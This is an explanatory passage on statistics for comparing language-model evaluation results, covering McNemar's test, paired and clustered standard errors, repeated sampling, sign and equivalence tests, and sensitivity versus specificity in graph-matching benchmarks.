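*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model as a control, since any difference between them must be noise. To apply this control to IsoSci, an evaluator could run Qwen3-32B twice with reasoning off and count the second run's "gains" over the first. If there were about 20, noise alone could explain the 21 gains from reasoning. The evaluator could also calculate the same ratio for losses that came to 91.3% for gains. If losses fell on one member of a pair just as often,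 the ratio would not show what reasoning adds.

### Testing the changed answers

McNemar's test compares gains with losses and ignores questions whose result stayed the same. The version that Abdaljalil and colleagues used is:

statistic = (|gains − losses| − 1)² / (gains + losses)

For Qwen3-32B, the test statistic is (1 − 1)² / 41 = 0, so there is no evidence of an overall effect. For o3-mini, it is (71 − 1)² / 103, or about 47.6, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

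Analyzing matched questions together also makes a test more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference in score on each question and calculating:

standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of questions)

Suppose a model gets 62% of 500 questions right with familiar names and 55% of the same questions right with placeholders. If 10% of answers go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right, the standard error of the seven-point gap is 1.6 points. Treating the two versions as unrelated sets of questions would give 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so comparing the two answers to each question narrows it from roughly 1–13 points to 4–10.

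Asking each question more than once also reduces noise. Miller separates the variation between questions from the variation between a model's answers to the same question. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each one twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. Repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variation comes from the choice of questions.

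Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared on the same test, variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance if the evaluator compares only their overall scores. Comparing them question by question lowers the threshold to eight points, and also using repeated answers to each question lowers it to between two and four.

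Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next token, does not replace repeated sampling. A model that favors "yes" by 51% to 49% will then answer "yes" every time. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, the variance stays as high as with a single sampled answer, and repetition can no longer reduce it. For yes-or-no questions without written reasoning, it is better to record the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Yu and Zhou already had these probabilities for CLadder, so they could have reported the average change in probability alongside the name gap.

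### What counts as one observation?

Five hundred questions about 25 stories aren't 500 independent pieces of evidence. If a model misunderstands one story, it may get all 20 of that story's questions wrong. With m questions per story and a correlation of r between their results, the variance is larger by a factor of about:

1 + (m − 1) × r

If r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the 500 questions give about as much information as 104 independent ones. The standard error of the gap in the earlier example rises from 1.6 to 3.5 points, so a seven-point gap only just reaches significance. Here r is the correlation between the gaps, not the scores. Caliper's gap varied widely from story to story, which is a reason to check this correlation.

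Miller found an effect of this size on DROP, a reading test, where grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, handles such groups by resampling whole clusters instead of single questions. The same method applies to several answers to one question, and *A Calibrated Instrument* uses it for paraphrases.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. To estimate how a model would do on these exact questions again, an evaluator needs to account only for variation in the model's answers. To support a claim about new topics, the evaluator has to treat each story as one unit, and three stories are very few, however many questions each one has. The strength of a claim about language models in general depends on how many different models the evaluator tested.

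Yu and Zhou used models as the unit in their sign test, which considers only whether each gap is positive or negative. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, five independent models would all have positive gaps with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.031. They report this p-value, which is the smallest a one-sided sign test can give with five models. The smallest for a two-sided test is 1/16. The p-value would be the same if every gap were a positive tenth of a point.

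The models' scores also weren't independent, since all five models answered the same questions. A batch with unusually many broken sentences could have lowered all their placeholder scores together. The width of Yu and Zhou's confidence interval, 6.4 to 8.8 points, matches what resampling the five models' gaps would produce, so it doesn't reflect uncertainty about the questions either.

They later combined 40 results from 14 models and three benchmarks. Of these, 39 were positive, for a p-value of about 4 in 100 billion. But the results aren't fully independent, because they include three versions of DeepSeek-V3 and every model answered the same questions. In the extreme case where all models moved together on each benchmark, there would be only three independent results, and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/8. The consistent direction is still good evidence that the gap isn't a peculiarity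 of one model, but the p-value greatly overstates the strength of that evidence.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that confidence intervals that ignore the choice of prompt wording and judge model become less reliable as data grows, because the interval shrinks while the result still depends on those choices. For matched stories, adding phrasings may therefore be more useful than adding questions from the same template.

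### When no significant difference isn't "no difference"

A small test can easily miss transfer. Claude's 17.9% saving in *Grounding Before Generalizing* was not significant (p = 0.09), but the published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval from roughly −3% to 38%, which includes both zero and the 33% that people saved. Detecting a saving of Claude's size 80% of the time would take about 160 runs per condition, and the study had about 60.

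A claim that a model treats two surfaces alike needs an equivalence test. The evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, such as three points, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses this kind of test. With a three-point limit, a one-point gap with an interval from −4 to 6 would fail, even though it is not significantly different from zero.

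Floor and ceiling effects can produce a small gap even in a large test. A model that answers 98% of weather questions correctly without a source can gain at most two points from one. To correct for a low starting score, an evaluator can divide the gap by the starting accuracy above guessing. Caliper's nine large models lost 6.7 points on CLadder's intervention questions, where they started 14.2 points above guessing, and 29.6 points on CRASS, a four-option test where they started 66.6 points above. They therefore lost similar shares of their advantage over guessing, 47% and 44%. A test needs easier questions if the starting score is near chance, because dividing by less than a point can make noise look like a large effect.

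### Separate scores for "same" and "different"

An average score can also hide a model's preference for one answer. *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B whether two graphs had the same structure. In 400 pairs, the graphs had different structures. In another 400, the second graph was a copy of the first with its points relabeled, so the right answer was "same".

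Two scores separate the models' abilities:

- Sensitivity = "same" pairs judged the same / all "same" pairs
- Specificity = "different" pairs judged different / all "different" pairs

The table gives results in percent for one way of writing the graphs, with a prompt explaining that the labels were arbitrary. The last column is calculated, and shows what each model would score if nine out of ten pairs were different.

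| Model | Specificity | Sensitivity | Average of the two | Accuracy with 90% "different" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.8 | 16.0 | 57.4 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 39.2 | 68.7 | 92.3 |

Gemini answered "different" every time, which would score 90% on the unbalanced test. Across all prompts and formats, the three models' specificity was between 91.5% and 100%, and their sensitivity was between 0% and 39.2%. Even when the different graphs had the same number of points, links, and links at each point, the models rejected at least 88% of them. Without the relabeled copies in the test, that would look like careful structural comparison.

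The low sensitivity doesn't show that relabeling confused the models, because the researchers never showed them two identical copies with the same labels. A model that called those different too would be biased toward that answer. The prompts also didn't allow written reasoning, so newer models that reason before answering could do much better.

It is also useful to score matched versions and foils separately for causal stories. Suppose one model gets 95% of matched versions and 25% of foils right, and another gets 60% of each. Both average 60%, but the first model mostly repeats the answer that goes with the familiar wording.
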